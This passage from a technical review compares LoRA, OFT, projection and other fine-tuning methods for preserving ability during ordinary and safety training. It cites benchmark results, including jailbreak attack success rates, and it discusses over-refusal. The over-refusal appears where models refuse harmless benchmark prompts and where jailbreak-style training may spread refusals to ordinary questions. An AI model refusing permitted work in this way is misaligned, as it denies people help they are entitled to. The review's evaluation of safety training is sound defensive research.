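| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics (blocks of 32, rank 8) | +11.6 | −2.6 | +7.2 | −7.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics (blocks of 64, rank 16) | +10.9 | −11.0 | +9.6 | −12.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, medicine (blocks of 32, rank 8) | +2.3 | −4.6 | +1.6 | −10.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, medicine (blocks of 32, rank 8) | −1.9 | −12.5 | −3.1 | −25.0 |

OFT forgot less in all four comparisons and also learned more, so poorer learning cannot explain its better retention. But the advantage almost disappeared on mathematics when both methods had twice as many parameters. Full fine-tuning gained 15.3 points on mathematics, more than either method, and lost 12.7 on the general tests, only slightly more than rank-16 LoRA. When the mathematics training used reinforcement learning instead of supervised training, Qwen's general score rose slightly with all three methods.

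Li, Lu and Liu (2026), in *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?*, object that *PEFT-Arena* used one learning rate for LoRA, OFT and their variants, and ran each configuration only once. The learning rate is probably the more serious problem, because the same rate can produce updates of very different sizes in LoRA and OFT. The single runs probably matter less, since Zhao and colleagues found that even a small difference on the same benchmark, a loss of 2.35 points for their own rotation method against 2.60 for OFTv2, held up over three runs of each.

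Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on 20,000 mathematics or programming examples. They chose the learning rate for each method separately from five candidates and ran every configuration three times. They measured forgetting as the rise in the model's average loss per token on 200 Wikipedia articles.

LoRA caused the least forgetting of six methods in four of the six mathematics settings and in both programming settings. LoRA and OFT differed most on Llama with programming data, where the loss rose by 0.011 with LoRA and 0.025 with OFT. Scores on two programming tests were similar. OFT caused the least forgetting on Llama with mathematics data at the largest parameter count. LoRA caused the most forgetting on Qwen at the smallest parameter count, where the selected learning rate was high.

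OFT also did mostly worse than LoRA on images. Li and colleagues taught the image generator FLUX.2 to draw each of 28 objects, then gave it unrelated prompts such as the Eiffel Tower at night. LoRA and OFT reproduced the objects about equally well, but OFT changed the unrelated pictures more at every parameter count. With the largest OFT blocks, the change was almost three times as large as with LoRA. However, OFT had lower error in reconstructing ordinary photographs from noise at three of the four parameter counts.

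The studies may disagree partly because they measure forgetting differently. Badly formatted answers may lower the scores in *PEFT-Arena*, but they cannot affect a loss measured on Wikipedia text. After medical training, the Llama models in *PEFT-Arena* scored about 15% on WinoGrande with both OFT and LoRA, far below the 50% expected from guessing, but they still scored 58% (OFT) and 59% (LoRA) on MMLU. Many of the WinoGrande answers must have been unusable. If the same happened on the main general tests, OFT's advantage there could partly reflect better formatting.

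Li and colleagues ran the better-controlled experiments, which give no reason to expect OFT to cause less forgetting than a well-tuned LoRA. *PEFT-Arena* trained for longer, with four passes over 50,000 mathematics examples, so rotations may still help in long runs. Neither study tested BOFT, and its effect on retained knowledge is still unknown.

Li and colleagues also found that LoRA comes close to preserving the geometry that OFT protects. At the largest parameter counts, none of the six methods changed the average hyperspherical energy by more than 0.01%. The singular values hardly moved either, for a simple reason. For a small update, the change in the i-th singular value of W₀ is approximately

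uᵢᵀ · ΔW · vᵢ

where uᵢ and vᵢ are the matching output and input directions. For a square matrix of width 4,096, only 4,096 of the 16.8 million components of an update have this form. A small random update therefore changes the singular values by only about 1/64 of its own size. In the LoRA models trained from Llama, the figure was 3% to 4%. If almost every fine-tuned model keeps its geometry, keeping it exactly is unlikely to make much difference to forgetting.

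### Keeping updates away from dominant directions

Forgetting depended consistently on which singular directions changed. Li and colleagues divided the singular directions of each trained matrix into strong, middle and weak groups and restored one group at a time to its original state. Restoring the strongest directions reduced forgetting the most for every method. This lowered the LoRA model's mathematics accuracy by only one point on Qwen but by 27 points on Llama, so much of what the Llama model had learned was in the same directions as the changes that caused forgetting.

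*OPLoRA* (2025) keeps LoRA away from these directions from the beginning. It projects the update on both sides:

ΔW = (I − UₖUₖᵀ) · BA · (I − VₖVₖᵀ)

The columns of Uₖ and Vₖ are the output and input directions of W₀ with the k largest singular values. Since ΔW·vᵢ is zero for each of these input directions, the updated matrix maps them to the same outputs as before. Unlike NSPO, this projection needs no stored text, but it assumes that old abilities depend on these directions.

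*PEFT-Arena* tested a related method, KeepLoRA, and its results showed both the benefit and the drawback of this assumption. On Qwen trained with mathematics data, KeepLoRA lost 3.2 points of general ability, while plain LoRA at the same rank lost 7.8, but KeepLoRA gained only 5.2 points in mathematics, compared with 7.2 for plain LoRA. On Llama, the constraint prevented the learning it was supposed to allow, and the mathematics score fell by 12.4 points after training on mathematics.

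Projection can also leave general ability unprotected. O-LoRA trains a model on several tasks in sequence and keeps each new update perpendicular to those from earlier tasks. In *GeRe*, the model trained with O-LoRA did reasonably well on the sequence of tasks but clearly lost general ability, which the constraint does not cover. *Estimating and Orthogonalizing Unknown Pre-training Gradients for Continual Fine-tuning* (2026) instead estimates the gradients of the original pretraining and keeps the updates perpendicular to those. After Qwen3-8B was trained on a sequence of tasks, its score on the humanities part of MMLU fell by 7.6 points with plain LoRA, 6.9 with O-LoRA and 3.0 with the new method.

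## Experiments with low-rank safety training

In ordinary fine-tuning, LoRA preserved old abilities on some tasks but not on others, and the learning rate often mattered as much as the method. Safety training is narrower and usually shorter, so LoRA might do better there. Two research groups report that it prevents nearly all the capability loss. A third group, which used LoRA only as a baseline, found that it often caused more capability loss than full fine-tuning.

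### LoRA in reinforcement learning from human feedback

One early study used low-rank updates mainly to save memory. Sun, Gupta and Iyyer (2023), in *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization*, applied LoRA to the PPO stage of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which has to keep several large models in memory at once. They started from a version of LLaMA 7B that already followed instructions and trained rank-8 updates to its attention matrices. These updates amounted to about 0.2% of the model's weights and took two GPUs to train instead of eight. The researchers lacked the resources to run full fine-tuning, so they compared their model with a fully fine-tuned one released by the AlpacaFarm project.

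The two models were about equally helpful. Automated judges preferred the LoRA model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model 47.5% of the time, and the fully fine-tuned model's answers 46.7% of the time. Sun, Gupta and Iyyer tested factuality by asking each model for 183 short biographies and checking every claim in them.

| Model | Correct claims (%) | Claims per biography |
|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 39.7 | 19.3 |
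| PPO with full fine-tuning | 34.5 | 37.1 |
| PPO with LoRA | 39.4 | 26.7 |
| PPO with LoRA, no KL penalty | 38.4 | 33.9 |

Full fine-tuning lowered factual accuracy by five points, while LoRA hardly changed it. The fully fine-tuned model also wrote longer biographies, and a model that adds more detail may have to guess more often. Length probably doesn't fully explain the drop, because the LoRA model in the last row wrote nearly as many claims and was still more accurate.

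That model was trained without the KL penalty, which normally discourages a model from drifting from its original output probabilities. Its win rate was 48.2%, so removing the penalty did no harm. Sun, Gupta and Iyyer conjecture that LoRA restrains the model enough by itself. But the model's outputs eventually drifted about six times as far from the original ones as they did with the standard penalty, so the low rank did not keep its behaviour close to the original model's. Testing the conjecture would require full fine-tuning without the penalty. The training also had no safety objective, so the experiment shows only that LoRA can reduce a side effect of alignment training in general.

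### Refusal training on reasoning models

Xue and Mirzasoleiman tested whether LoRA could reduce the loss of reasoning ability that Huang and colleagues had described after refusal training. They trained three reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on Huang and colleagues' DirectRefusal data. Two of the models were built on Qwen (7 and 14 billion weights) and one on Llama (8 billion). By default, they applied LoRA at rank 1 to the MLP layers, which process each token separately.

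Xue and Mirzasoleiman measured safety with StrongREJECT's 310 harmful requests and with BeaverTails, which covers 14 kinds of harm, and used a moderation model to judge the answers. They tested reasoning with AIME 2024, GPQA and the programming benchmarks HumanEval and MBPP, and each model answered every question in these tests eight times. They ran full fine-tuning for five passes over the data and LoRA for ten, testing the model after every pass.

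Full fine-tuning made all three models much safer but worse at reasoning. LoRA made them about as safe and kept their reasoning scores close to the original ones. With LoRA, the 14B model lost a little on the programming tasks, the 8B model lost a little on AIME, and the 7B model improved on all the reasoning tests. The plots show every checkpoint instead of a single final score for each method, so readers can compare models at similar levels of safety.

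With the batch sizes that Xue and Mirzasoleiman list, LoRA took two to four times as many training steps as full fine-tuning, so shorter training does not explain its advantage. A more serious concern is that they used the same learning rate, 0.00005, for both methods. Thinking Machines found that LoRA works best at about ten times the learning rate that suits full fine-tuning, so the shared rate probably put full fine-tuning at a disadvantage. Full fine-tuning at a lower rate might have reached the same safety with less capability loss.

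Some of the measured capability loss also came from refusals. The standard code for the programming tests starts each answer with a sentence announcing a Python script. Xue and Mirzasoleiman removed this sentence because it forced the fully fine-tuned model to write code when it "would otherwise often refuse to answer". It also made the other models skip their reasoning. Removing it shows more accurately how the models behave in use, but it means LoRA's advantage on programming partly reflects fewer refusals of harmless tasks. They did not count refusals on any of the benchmarks.

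### Rank, modules and layers

Xue and Mirzasoleiman then varied the LoRA settings on the 14B model to find the smallest update that still worked. They compared the settings' Pareto frontiers. A checkpoint is on the frontier if no other checkpoint from the same run is better on safety or reasoning without being worse on the other.

Rank 1 gave the best frontier on AIME and one of the best on GPQA. This agrees with the paper's regression theorem, in which unnecessary rank damages the base task, and with earlier findings that a single direction inside a model can control refusal. However, small differences between ranks are unreliable because AIME has only 30 problems and each frontier is selected from ten checkpoints, which favors lucky scores.

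Training the attention layers as well as the MLP layers made little difference. Each MLP layer in these models has three matrices. The up and gate projections expand the token's vector, and the down projection shrinks it back. LoRA on the up projection alone did as well as LoRA on all three, and better on the programming tasks. The gate and down projections gave worse results on their own. Xue and Mirzasoleiman do not know why the up projection works best.

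The last comparison applied LoRA only to the up projections in 16 of the model's 48 layers. On AIME and GPQA, training the middle layers (17 to 32) worked as well as training all layers, but it worked slightly less well on programming. Early layers (5 to 20) and late layers (25 to 40) gave clearly worse trade-offs. The late group shares half of its layers with the middle group, so training some of the middle layers was evidently not enough.

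Xue and Mirzasoleiman also tried to remove the small losses that remained. They projected a finished rank-4 update away from the 64 strongest singular directions of the original weights, on both the input and output sides. This made the model less safe, so they scaled up the remaining update. The best version was safer than plain LoRA and better at reasoning, as measured by AIME or GPQA. On programming, it was slightly better on one test and slightly worse on the other. They tried several scaling factors and judged them on the same benchmarks, which favours the projected version. They describe the gains as modest and inconsistent.

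### LoRA on instruction-tuned models

LoRA no longer offered a good trade-off between safety and other abilities when Xue and Mirzasoleiman gave safety training to Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small model that follows instructions but does not write out long chains of thought. They measured its other abilities with three language-understanding tests, COPA, MultiRC and CB. In line with their theory, they attribute the result to instruction following being a simpler ability than reasoning.

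Mou and colleagues found that LoRA worked well on four larger instruction-tuned models, where it should have struggled if that explanation were right. They trained with LoRA on the same jailbreak prompts and safe answers they used for full fine-tuning, again without general data. The LoRA updates had rank 8, or rank 16 for the 14B model. The table compares full fine-tuning and LoRA for refusal SFT. The attack columns show the percentage of WildJailbreak prompts that led to an unsafe answer.

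| Model | Attacks: before | Attacks: full | Attacks: LoRA | MATH-500: before | MATH-500: full | MATH-500: LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.05 | 0.05 | 7.80 | 71.2 | 60.4 | 70.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 29.55 | 0.10 | 6.10 | 74.8 | 59.4 | 71.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.30 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 45.8 | 32.6 | 45.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 56.70 | 0.00 | 7.15 | 10.0 | 0.4 | 12.6 |

With LoRA, every model kept nearly all of its mathematics score and lost between 1 and 3.5 points on MMLU. The failure on Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct may therefore be due more to the model's size than to the kind of ability tested, although the two experiments also used different data and tests.

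For three of the four models, full fine-tuning and LoRA reached different levels of safety, so the comparison does not hold safety constant. On Qwen2.5-7B, full fine-tuning stopped almost every attack, while 7.80% still succeeded against the LoRA model. An earlier checkpoint of the full run might have matched LoRA's attack rate and scored above 60.4 in mathematics. On Llama-3.1-8B, the attack rates differ by only 0.4 points, but the LoRA model scored 13 points higher on MATH-500.

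In Mou and colleagues' experiments on Qwen2.5-7B, LoRA fine-tuning on safety data alone produced a model that was both safer and better at mathematics than full fine-tuning on a mixture of safety and general data. Attacks on the fully fine-tuned model succeeded 16.25% of the time, and it scored 61.4 on MATH-500. LoRA also did better on both measures with Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-8B. With Mistral-7B, it was safer but scored slightly lower on MATH-500.

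LoRA worked less well with DPO. It preserved general ability, but 29.40% of attacks still succeeded against Qwen2.5-7B and 40.00% against Mistral-7B, compared with 15.95% and 0.05% after full DPO. Full DPO badly damaged Mistral-7B, cutting its HumanEval score from 40.24 to 21.70, so neither method gave a good result on that model. On Qwen2.5-7B, LoRA may have preserved more ability only because it changed the model less.

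Developers often repeat safety training as they discover new attacks. Mou and colleagues imitated this by splitting the 15 kinds of jailbreak in their data into three groups and training on them in three rounds. With LoRA, the attack success rate on Llama-3.1-8B fell to 10.80%, then 5.75%, then 1.50%, and MMLU stayed within a point of its original 54.48. With full fine-tuning, the attack success rate ended at 8.65% and MMLU at 44.65. But the LoRA model was trained with refusal SFT and the fully fine-tuned model with DPO, so the difference may come from the training objective. The stable MMLU score under LoRA contrasts with Shuttleworth and colleagues' result on RoBERTa, where repeated LoRA training increased forgetting, but they trained on six different tasks, which is a harder test than three rounds on closely related data.

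Mou and colleagues found that varying the rank had small effects. Models trained at very high ranks were less safe, and those trained at very low ranks lost slightly more general ability. The regression theory predicts the reverse for general ability. The paper reports only one value of α, 16. If α was fixed, the scaling factor α/r fell from 4 at rank 4 to 0.8 at rank 20, so the low-rank models may have lost more ability because they received a stronger update.

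Mou and colleagues also measured how far training moved the models' internal representations. Compared with full fine-tuning, LoRA moved them less on harmless instructions and more on jailbreak prompts, as a targeted safety update should. This measurement does not depend on how a benchmark scores answers.

### LoRA as a baseline in the OGPSA study

Sun and colleagues included LoRA among the baselines for OGPSA, their gradient-projection method. They trained the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on 10,000 harmful requests. Before safety training, Llama scored 67.28 and Qwen 64.33 on IFEval, an instruction-following test that was one of their tests of general ability.

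The table compares full fine-tuning with LoRA. A higher StrongREJECT score means the model gave less help with requests disguised by two kinds of jailbreak. The WildChat column gives the percentage of toxic user requests that the model refused.

| Model and training | IFEval: full | IFEval: LoRA | StrongREJECT: full | StrongREJECT: LoRA | WildChat: full | WildChat: LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
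| Llama, SFT | 57.12 | 51.20 | 97.27 | 96.62 | 50.0 | 42.6 |
| Llama, DPO | 41.22 | 58.99 | 97.66 | 87.35 | 42.8 | 43.8 |
| Llama, SFT then DPO | 43.25 | 16.82 | 99.87 | 99.93 | 59.4 | 80.8 |
| Qwen, SFT | 57.30 | 51.39 | 90.48 | 95.54 | 64.2 | 68.8 |
| Qwen, DPO | 63.22 | 61.55 | 63.60 | 68.96 | 41.4 | 42.8 |
| Qwen, SFT then DPO | 51.94 | 29.39 | 95.53 | 100.00 | 65.8 | 69.9 |

LoRA scored lower than full fine-tuning on IFEval in five of the six comparisons. Scores fell most after two stages of training, which left Llama with a quarter of its original score. The exception was DPO on Llama, where LoRA scored almost 18 points higher.

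Differences in safety could account for much of this. In five of the six rows, the model with the higher StrongREJECT score had the lower IFEval score, regardless of which one was trained with LoRA. On Qwen, LoRA produced a safer model than full fine-tuning in every row, so it may have lost more capability because it changed the model's behaviour more. The exception is SFT on Llama, where the fully fine-tuned model was slightly safer on StrongREJECT and WildChat and still scored six points higher on IFEval. This row is the clearest evidence against LoRA in the study, although each score comes from a single run.

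Unusable answers probably account for part of the collapse in scores after two stages. On GPQA, the LoRA version of Llama scored 10.27, far below the 25 expected from guessing, so it must often have refused or failed to name an option. It also refused 80.8% of the toxic requests, far more than any other model in the table. Its IFEval score of 16.82 may therefore be due more to over-refusal than to a lost ability to follow instructions.

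### Why the results conflict

The training recipes in the three studies differ in almost every respect.

| Setting | Xue and Mirzasoleiman | Mou and colleagues | Sun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting models | reasoning models, 7B to 14B | instruction-tuned, 7B to 14B | instruction-tuned, 7B and 8B |
| Safety data | harmful questions with a fixed thought and a refusal | about 4,000 jailbreak prompts with safe answers | 10,000 harmful requests with refusals |
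| LoRA rank | 1 | 8, or 16 for the 14B model | not stated |
| Learning rate, full | 0.00005 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 |
| Learning rate, LoRA | 0.00005 | 0.00001 | 0.0001 |
| LoRA rate divided by full rate | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| Passes over the data (SFT) | 5 full, 10 LoRA | 3 | 3 |
| Stopping rule | tests after every pass | fixed length | fixed length |
| IFEval | no | no | yes |

The learning rates could explain much of the conflict. If LoRA works best at about ten times the rate for full fine-tuning, Xue and Mirzasoleiman set the full fine-tuning rate too high relative to LoRA's, and Sun and colleagues set it too low. In both studies, the method with the relatively high rate usually lost more capability. Sun and colleagues took their LoRA rate from LoRA's official implementation. Mou and colleagues chose a ratio of ten after observing that high rates caused forgetting in full fine-tuning and low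 rates made LoRA learn slowly.

Sun and colleagues also trained LoRA for longer than Mou and colleagues did, making three passes over 10,000 examples compared with three over 4,000, and used ten times the learning rate. This fits Shuttleworth and colleagues' finding that high learning rates can make LoRA forget more than full fine-tuning without improving what it learns.

The studies also tested different abilities. LoRA did worst on IFEval, which neither Xue and Mirzasoleiman nor Mou and colleagues used. The MMLU results for LoRA hardly conflict. After SFT with LoRA, Llama and Qwen each lost two points in Sun and colleagues' experiments and about one point in Mou and colleagues', so both groups found that LoRA preserves most of a model's knowledge during refusal training. LoRA may damage the ability to follow exact instructions in all of these recipes, but only Sun and colleagues tested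 for it. The nearest test in Mou and colleagues' study, a set of open-ended conversations called MT-Bench, showed small losses for LoRA, with Llama's score falling from 7.43 to 7.31 out of ten.

The two studies differ far more in their results for full fine-tuning. Both groups fully fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B for three passes at the same learning rate. Its MMLU score fell from 54.48 to 9.34 in Mou and colleagues' study, but only from 71.07 to 70.00 in Sun and colleagues'. The scores before training also differ by 17 points, which is further evidence that Mou and colleagues' strict answer check was missing correct answers.

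The training data may account for the rest. Jailbreak prompts often surround a harmful request with detailed formatting instructions. A model that learns to refuse such prompts might also refuse harmless questions that come with formatting rules, as benchmark questions do. Sun and colleagues' harmful requests were probably simpler, which would have made their models less likely to make this mistake. If this is right, LoRA's large advantage in Mou and colleagues' study comes mostly from preventing refusals of harmless prompts. Nobody has tested this by training models with both methods on both datasets.

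Rank is a less likely explanation. Xue and Mirzasoleiman found good results at low ranks, as did Mou and colleagues, and their ablations suggest that moderate changes in rank matter little. The stopping rule could matter more, because Sun and colleagues' LoRA-tuned Qwen ended up safer after SFT than the fully fine-tuned version. An earlier LoRA checkpoint might have matched the fully fine-tuned model's safety with a smaller loss on IFEval.

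The largest failures came after SFT followed by DPO, and they may have a separate cause. LoRA's IFEval scores were much better after either stage alone. Each stage adds another low-rank update at a high learning rate, and Shuttleworth and colleagues found that intruder dimensions build up when LoRA training is repeated. Mou and colleagues ran three rounds of LoRA without such harm, but they used a tenth of the learning rate and never switched to a preference objective.

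The evidence for LoRA is clearest for refusal SFT with a moderate learning rate, when the aim is to preserve knowledge and mathematical ability. To compare the methods fairly, researchers would have to choose a learning rate for each one, test every checkpoint, and include IFEval and harmless prompts alongside the usual benchmarks.

### Starting LoRA from safety directions

Standard LoRA has to discover during training which directions affect safety. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation*, choose the directions beforehand. Their method, SAILS, uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a model's internal activations as combinations of many features, of which only a few are active at a time. Researchers can often give such a feature a plain description, such as "moral judgments". SAILS works in three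 steps:

1. Run safe and unsafe responses through the model and select the features whose average activity differs most between them.
2. Take the direction that belongs to each selected feature and reduce these directions to a small set of perpendicular ones.
3. Use this set as the starting value of LoRA's matrix B, then train as usual.

Since B determines which output directions the update can change, training starts with directions linked to safety, but B can move away from them during training. Wang and colleagues tried adding a penalty that keeps the model's activations near the chosen subspace. On Gemma-2-2B, 96.8% of answers were safe with the safety-linked starting point alone and 95.2% were safe with the penalty added.

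The experiments used LoRA at rank 16 to train three models on 11,532 safe conversations and a smaller amount of general data. Four multiple-choice tests of science, common sense and reading measured the models' general ability.

| Model and method | Safe answers (%) | Success of GCG attacks (%) | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, full | 92.2 | 19.7 | 0.313 |
| Gemma-2-9B, LoRA | 92.4 | 20.3 | 0.350 |
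| Gemma-2-9B, SAILS | 99.6 | 13.1 | 0.404 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, full | 92.8 | 19.2 | 0.339 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA | 92.0 | 20.9 | 0.652 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SAILS | 99.2 | 14.0 | 0.670 |

Full fine-tuning and plain LoRA made Llama almost equally safe, but LoRA scored nearly twice as high on general ability, which strongly favours LoRA. The learning rates were also reasonable, with LoRA's five times that of full fine-tuning. But two of the four ability tests offer four options per question and the other two offer two, so guessing would average about 0.375. The fully fine-tuned Llama scored below that, as did Gemma-2-9B with either standard method. These models must have given many unusable answers or picked up a bias towards wrong ones, so the scores do not measure how much knowledge LoRA saved.

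SAILS made all three models safer than plain LoRA did, without reducing their general ability. On Gemma-2-2B, applying it to four layers spread through the network gave 96.8% safe answers, compared with 92.4% for all 26 layers. Xue and Mirzasoleiman also found that a few layers suffice, but the two studies' results are less consistent on which ones. With SAILS, layer 5 alone gave 95.4% safe answers, almost as many as the best single layer.

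Wang and colleagues present SAILS as a remedy for a weakness of LoRA, which they say "consistently underperforms" full fine-tuning on safety. For this claim they cite Xue and Mirzasoleiman, who found the two methods about equally safe. Wang and colleagues' own results do not show a consistent gap either, since plain LoRA was slightly safer than full fine-tuning on Gemma-2-9B.

Their theoretical argument has a similar problem. They prove that directions from an ideal sparse autoencoder can recover an r-dimensional safety subspace almost perfectly, while the difference between the average activations on safe and unsafe responses has an error of √(r − 1) regardless of the amount of data. That difference is a single direction, so it cannot cover more than one dimension. LoRA learns r directions by gradient descent, so the proof does not apply to it.

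*Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (2025) concludes that reasoning training hides a model's original safety behaviour without removing it. This suggests another reason why a small update could plausibly be enough, since safety training would only have to restore existing behaviour. The paper's method, SafeReAct, does this by training LoRA adapters on only a few layers. On four reasoning models, it made responses to harmful prompts much safer without reducing reasoning performance, and it also worked on models specialised for fields such as medicine. Hidden safety behaviour cannot easily explain why rank 1 sufficed for Xue and Mirzasoleiman, however, because DeepSeek built the three models they used from base models, not from safety-trained versions.

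### Safety tests beyond plain harmful requests

LoRA's success at preserving capability matters less if jailbreaks can defeat the safety training. Xue and Mirzasoleiman tested only plain harmful requests, so their claim that LoRA is as safe as full fine-tuning does not cover jailbreaks. They excluded jailbreaks, arguing that stopping them usually takes other defences, such as input filters. The main claim for SafeReAct also concerns harmful prompts.

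Mou and colleagues tested jailbreaks most extensively, using WildJailbreak, 8,652 prompts built with six jailbreak techniques, and 5,000 prompts from SALAD-Bench. The LoRA models did well on the last two sets, with attack success rates of at most 1.24% after refusal SFT, but did worse on WildJailbreak. Full fine-tuning was safer on all three sets for every model, so LoRA may offer somewhat less protection against unfamiliar attacks. The attacks were fixed in advance, and Mou and colleagues note that real attackers would adapt to the model.

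The two jailbreaks in Sun and colleagues' StrongREJECT test rewrite a request, for example by misrepresenting its purpose. Sun and colleagues also ran a stronger attack that searches for text to append to the request, but not on the LoRA models. Wang and colleagues used an attack of this kind, called GCG, which succeeded slightly more often against plain LoRA than against full fine-tuning on all three of their models. On all three, LoRA also led to more harmful answers on average to HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful instructions from outside the training data. On Llama-3.1-8B, the average harm score was 1.27 for LoRA and 1.16 for full fine-tuning, on a scale from 1 to 5.

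Xue and Mirzasoleiman, Mou et al., Sun et al. and Wang et al. all report how often their models responded safely to harmful requests, but none reports how often they refused harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Sun et al. used XSTest but ran only its unsafe prompts. Running its harmless prompts would have shown whether their LoRA-tuned Llama model, which scored 16.82 on IFEval, had started to refuse almost everything.

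## Experiments with projected and rotated alignment updates

In LoRA, training determines the directions of a safety update, whereas projection methods rule out some directions in advance. OGPSA, NSPO and OrthAlign are projection methods with results from safety training. Rotation methods instead preserve the geometry of the weights, and the experiments on them that come closest to safety training use helpfulness data.

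### OGPSA in supervised and preference training

Sun and colleagues tested OGPSA, which removes the part of each safety gradient that lies along the gradients of general data. They used the same two models and 10,000 harmful requests as for their LoRA baseline. The table shows scores without projection before each arrow and scores with OGPSA after it. SimpleQA consists of short factual questions, and higher is better in every column. Before safety training, Llama scored 67.28 on IFEval, 71.07 on MMLU and 1.90 on SimpleQA, while Qwen scored 64.33, 73.50 and 3.33.

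| Model and training | IFEval | MMLU | SimpleQA | StrongREJECT | WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, SFT | 57.12 → 60.26 | 70.00 → 70.93 | 0.72 → 2.88 | 97.27 → 94.81 | 50.0 → 47.0 |
| Llama, DPO | 41.22 → 63.77 | 66.21 → 71.57 | 0.25 → 3.05 | 97.66 → 85.89 | 42.8 → 38.4 |
| Llama, SFT then DPO | 43.25 → 57.67 | 69.00 → 70.00 | 0.28 → 3.28 | 99.87 → 94.48 | 59.4 → 45.8 |
| Qwen, SFT | 57.30 → 63.03 | 72.00 → 73.21 | 0.79 → 3.61 | 90.48 → 87.37 | 64.2 → 57.6 |
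| Qwen, DPO | 63.22 → 63.40 | 73.43 → 72.79 | 1.57 → 3.35 | 63.60 → 72.64 | 41.4 → 49.4 |
| Qwen, SFT then DPO | 51.94 → 63.96 | 72.14 → 70.64 | 0.53 → 3.03 | 95.53 → 97.14 | 65.8 → 63.6 |

IFEval scores were higher with OGPSA in all six comparisons, and MMLU scores in four. But in four comparisons (all three on Llama and SFT on Qwen), the OGPSA model was less safe on both StrongREJECT and WildChat. Some of the capability it kept may be due to weaker safety training.

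The best evidence for OGPSA comes from Qwen after SFT and DPO, where the models trained with and without it were about equally safe. The OGPSA model scored 12 points higher on IFEval, almost as high as before safety training, but 1.5 points lower on MMLU. The comparison is also fairly clean for a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, because its StrongREJECT scores were close (86.53 without OGPSA and 85.38 with it). SFT alone lowered its IFEval score from 22.55 to 17.19, while SFT with OGPSA raised it to 23.84.

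The largest gain on IFEval, 22.6 points for DPO on Llama, came with a loss of 11.8 points on StrongREJECT. The LoRA model from the same study is a closer match to OGPSA on safety, with a StrongREJECT score of 87.35. OGPSA scored about five points higher than LoRA on IFEval but refused about five percentage points fewer of the toxic WildChat requests.

OGPSA did not make Qwen easier to attack with I-GCG, a version of the GCG attack. The attack succeeded 82% of the time against the original model, 32% after SFT and 26% after SFT with OGPSA. After DPO, the rate was 54% without OGPSA and 24% with it.

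Sun and colleagues summarise each run by its average gain, the mean percentage change from the original model over ten benchmarks, four of which test safety. After SFT and DPO, OGPSA raised the average gain from 33.98% to 42.74% on Qwen and from 19.74% to 32.98% on Llama. Most of the increase comes from SimpleQA, where scores are so low that small differences become large percentage changes. On Llama, OGPSA added three correct answers per hundred SimpleQA questions, which raised the average gain by 15.8 percentage points. This is more than the total increase of 13.2 points, so the average gain over the other nine benchmarks was lower with OGPSA than without it. On Qwen, SimpleQA accounts for 7.5 of the 8.8 points.

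### Which reference data protect which abilities

Sun and colleagues tested OGPSA on Qwen with different reference data. The standard version takes two directions from helpfulness and truthfulness data, and another version uses only GSM8K mathematics problems.

| Reference data | SFT: IFEval | SFT: SimpleQA | SFT: StrongREJECT | DPO: IFEval | DPO: SimpleQA | DPO: StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
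| none (no projection) | 57.30 | 0.79 | 90.48 | 63.22 | 1.57 | 63.60 |
| helpfulness | 58.04 | 1.16 | 91.60 | 62.48 | 1.94 | 72.75 |
| truthfulness | 62.85 | 3.70 | 86.09 | 61.74 | 3.17 | 70.74 |
| both, averaged into one direction | 63.40 | 3.49 | 88.60 | 61.00 | 3.28 | 72.87 |
| both, as two directions | 63.03 | 3.61 | 87.43 | 63.40 | 3.35 | 72.64 |
| mathematics | 60.63 | 3.44 | 91.23 | – | – | – |

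Sun and colleagues conclude from these results that the reference data should match the abilities a developer wants to keep. The SFT results do not fit this conclusion well. The truthfulness data protected instruction following, while the helpfulness data hardly did. Using mathematics problems as reference data restored the SimpleQA score to slightly above its level before safety training, even though the problems contain none of the facts that SimpleQA tests.

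The truthfulness and mathematics data both pair questions with correct answers, so their gradients may share a direction that protects a more general tendency to answer questions instead of refusing them. In that case, OGPSA would mainly prevent over-refusal, not the loss of knowledge. Sun and colleagues ran only the unsafe half of XSTest, so their results cannot confirm this.

The mathematics version also gave the most favourable result for projection under SFT, because it barely reduced safety. Its StrongREJECT and WildChat scores were slightly above those of plain SFT, and its IFEval score was 3.3 points higher.

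For DPO, the choice of reference data made little difference to IFEval scores. The test has about 540 prompts, so differences of two points are within sampling error. Every version of OGPSA made the DPO model safer, which is surprising because projection can only slow the immediate fall in the safety loss. This may be because the projected update generalised better to the jailbreaks in StrongREJECT, which differ from the training data.

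The number of reference examples had little effect. SFT with OGPSA scored 61.74 on IFEval with 50 examples per direction and 63.03 with the usual 200.

OGPSA needed to recompute the protected directions during training. SFT took about 234 steps, so refreshing the directions every 30 steps meant computing them eight times. When Sun and colleagues computed them only once, IFEval fell to 58.04 and SimpleQA to 1.02, close to the scores without projection. Ma and colleagues' analysis predicts this drop when the reference gradient changes during training. But OGPSA also draws a new batch of reference examples at each refresh, so the drop could instead have come from relying on a single noisy estimate.

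In DPO, refreshing every two steps instead of every five raised the StrongREJECT score from 72.64 to 80.59 but lowered the IFEval score from 63.40 to 59.89. The best interval therefore depends on how the developer weighs safety against capability.

OGPSA increased SFT time by 61%, from 1 hour 49 minutes to 2 hours 56 minutes. It processed only 11% more text, so most of the extra time probably went into handling and projecting the gradients.

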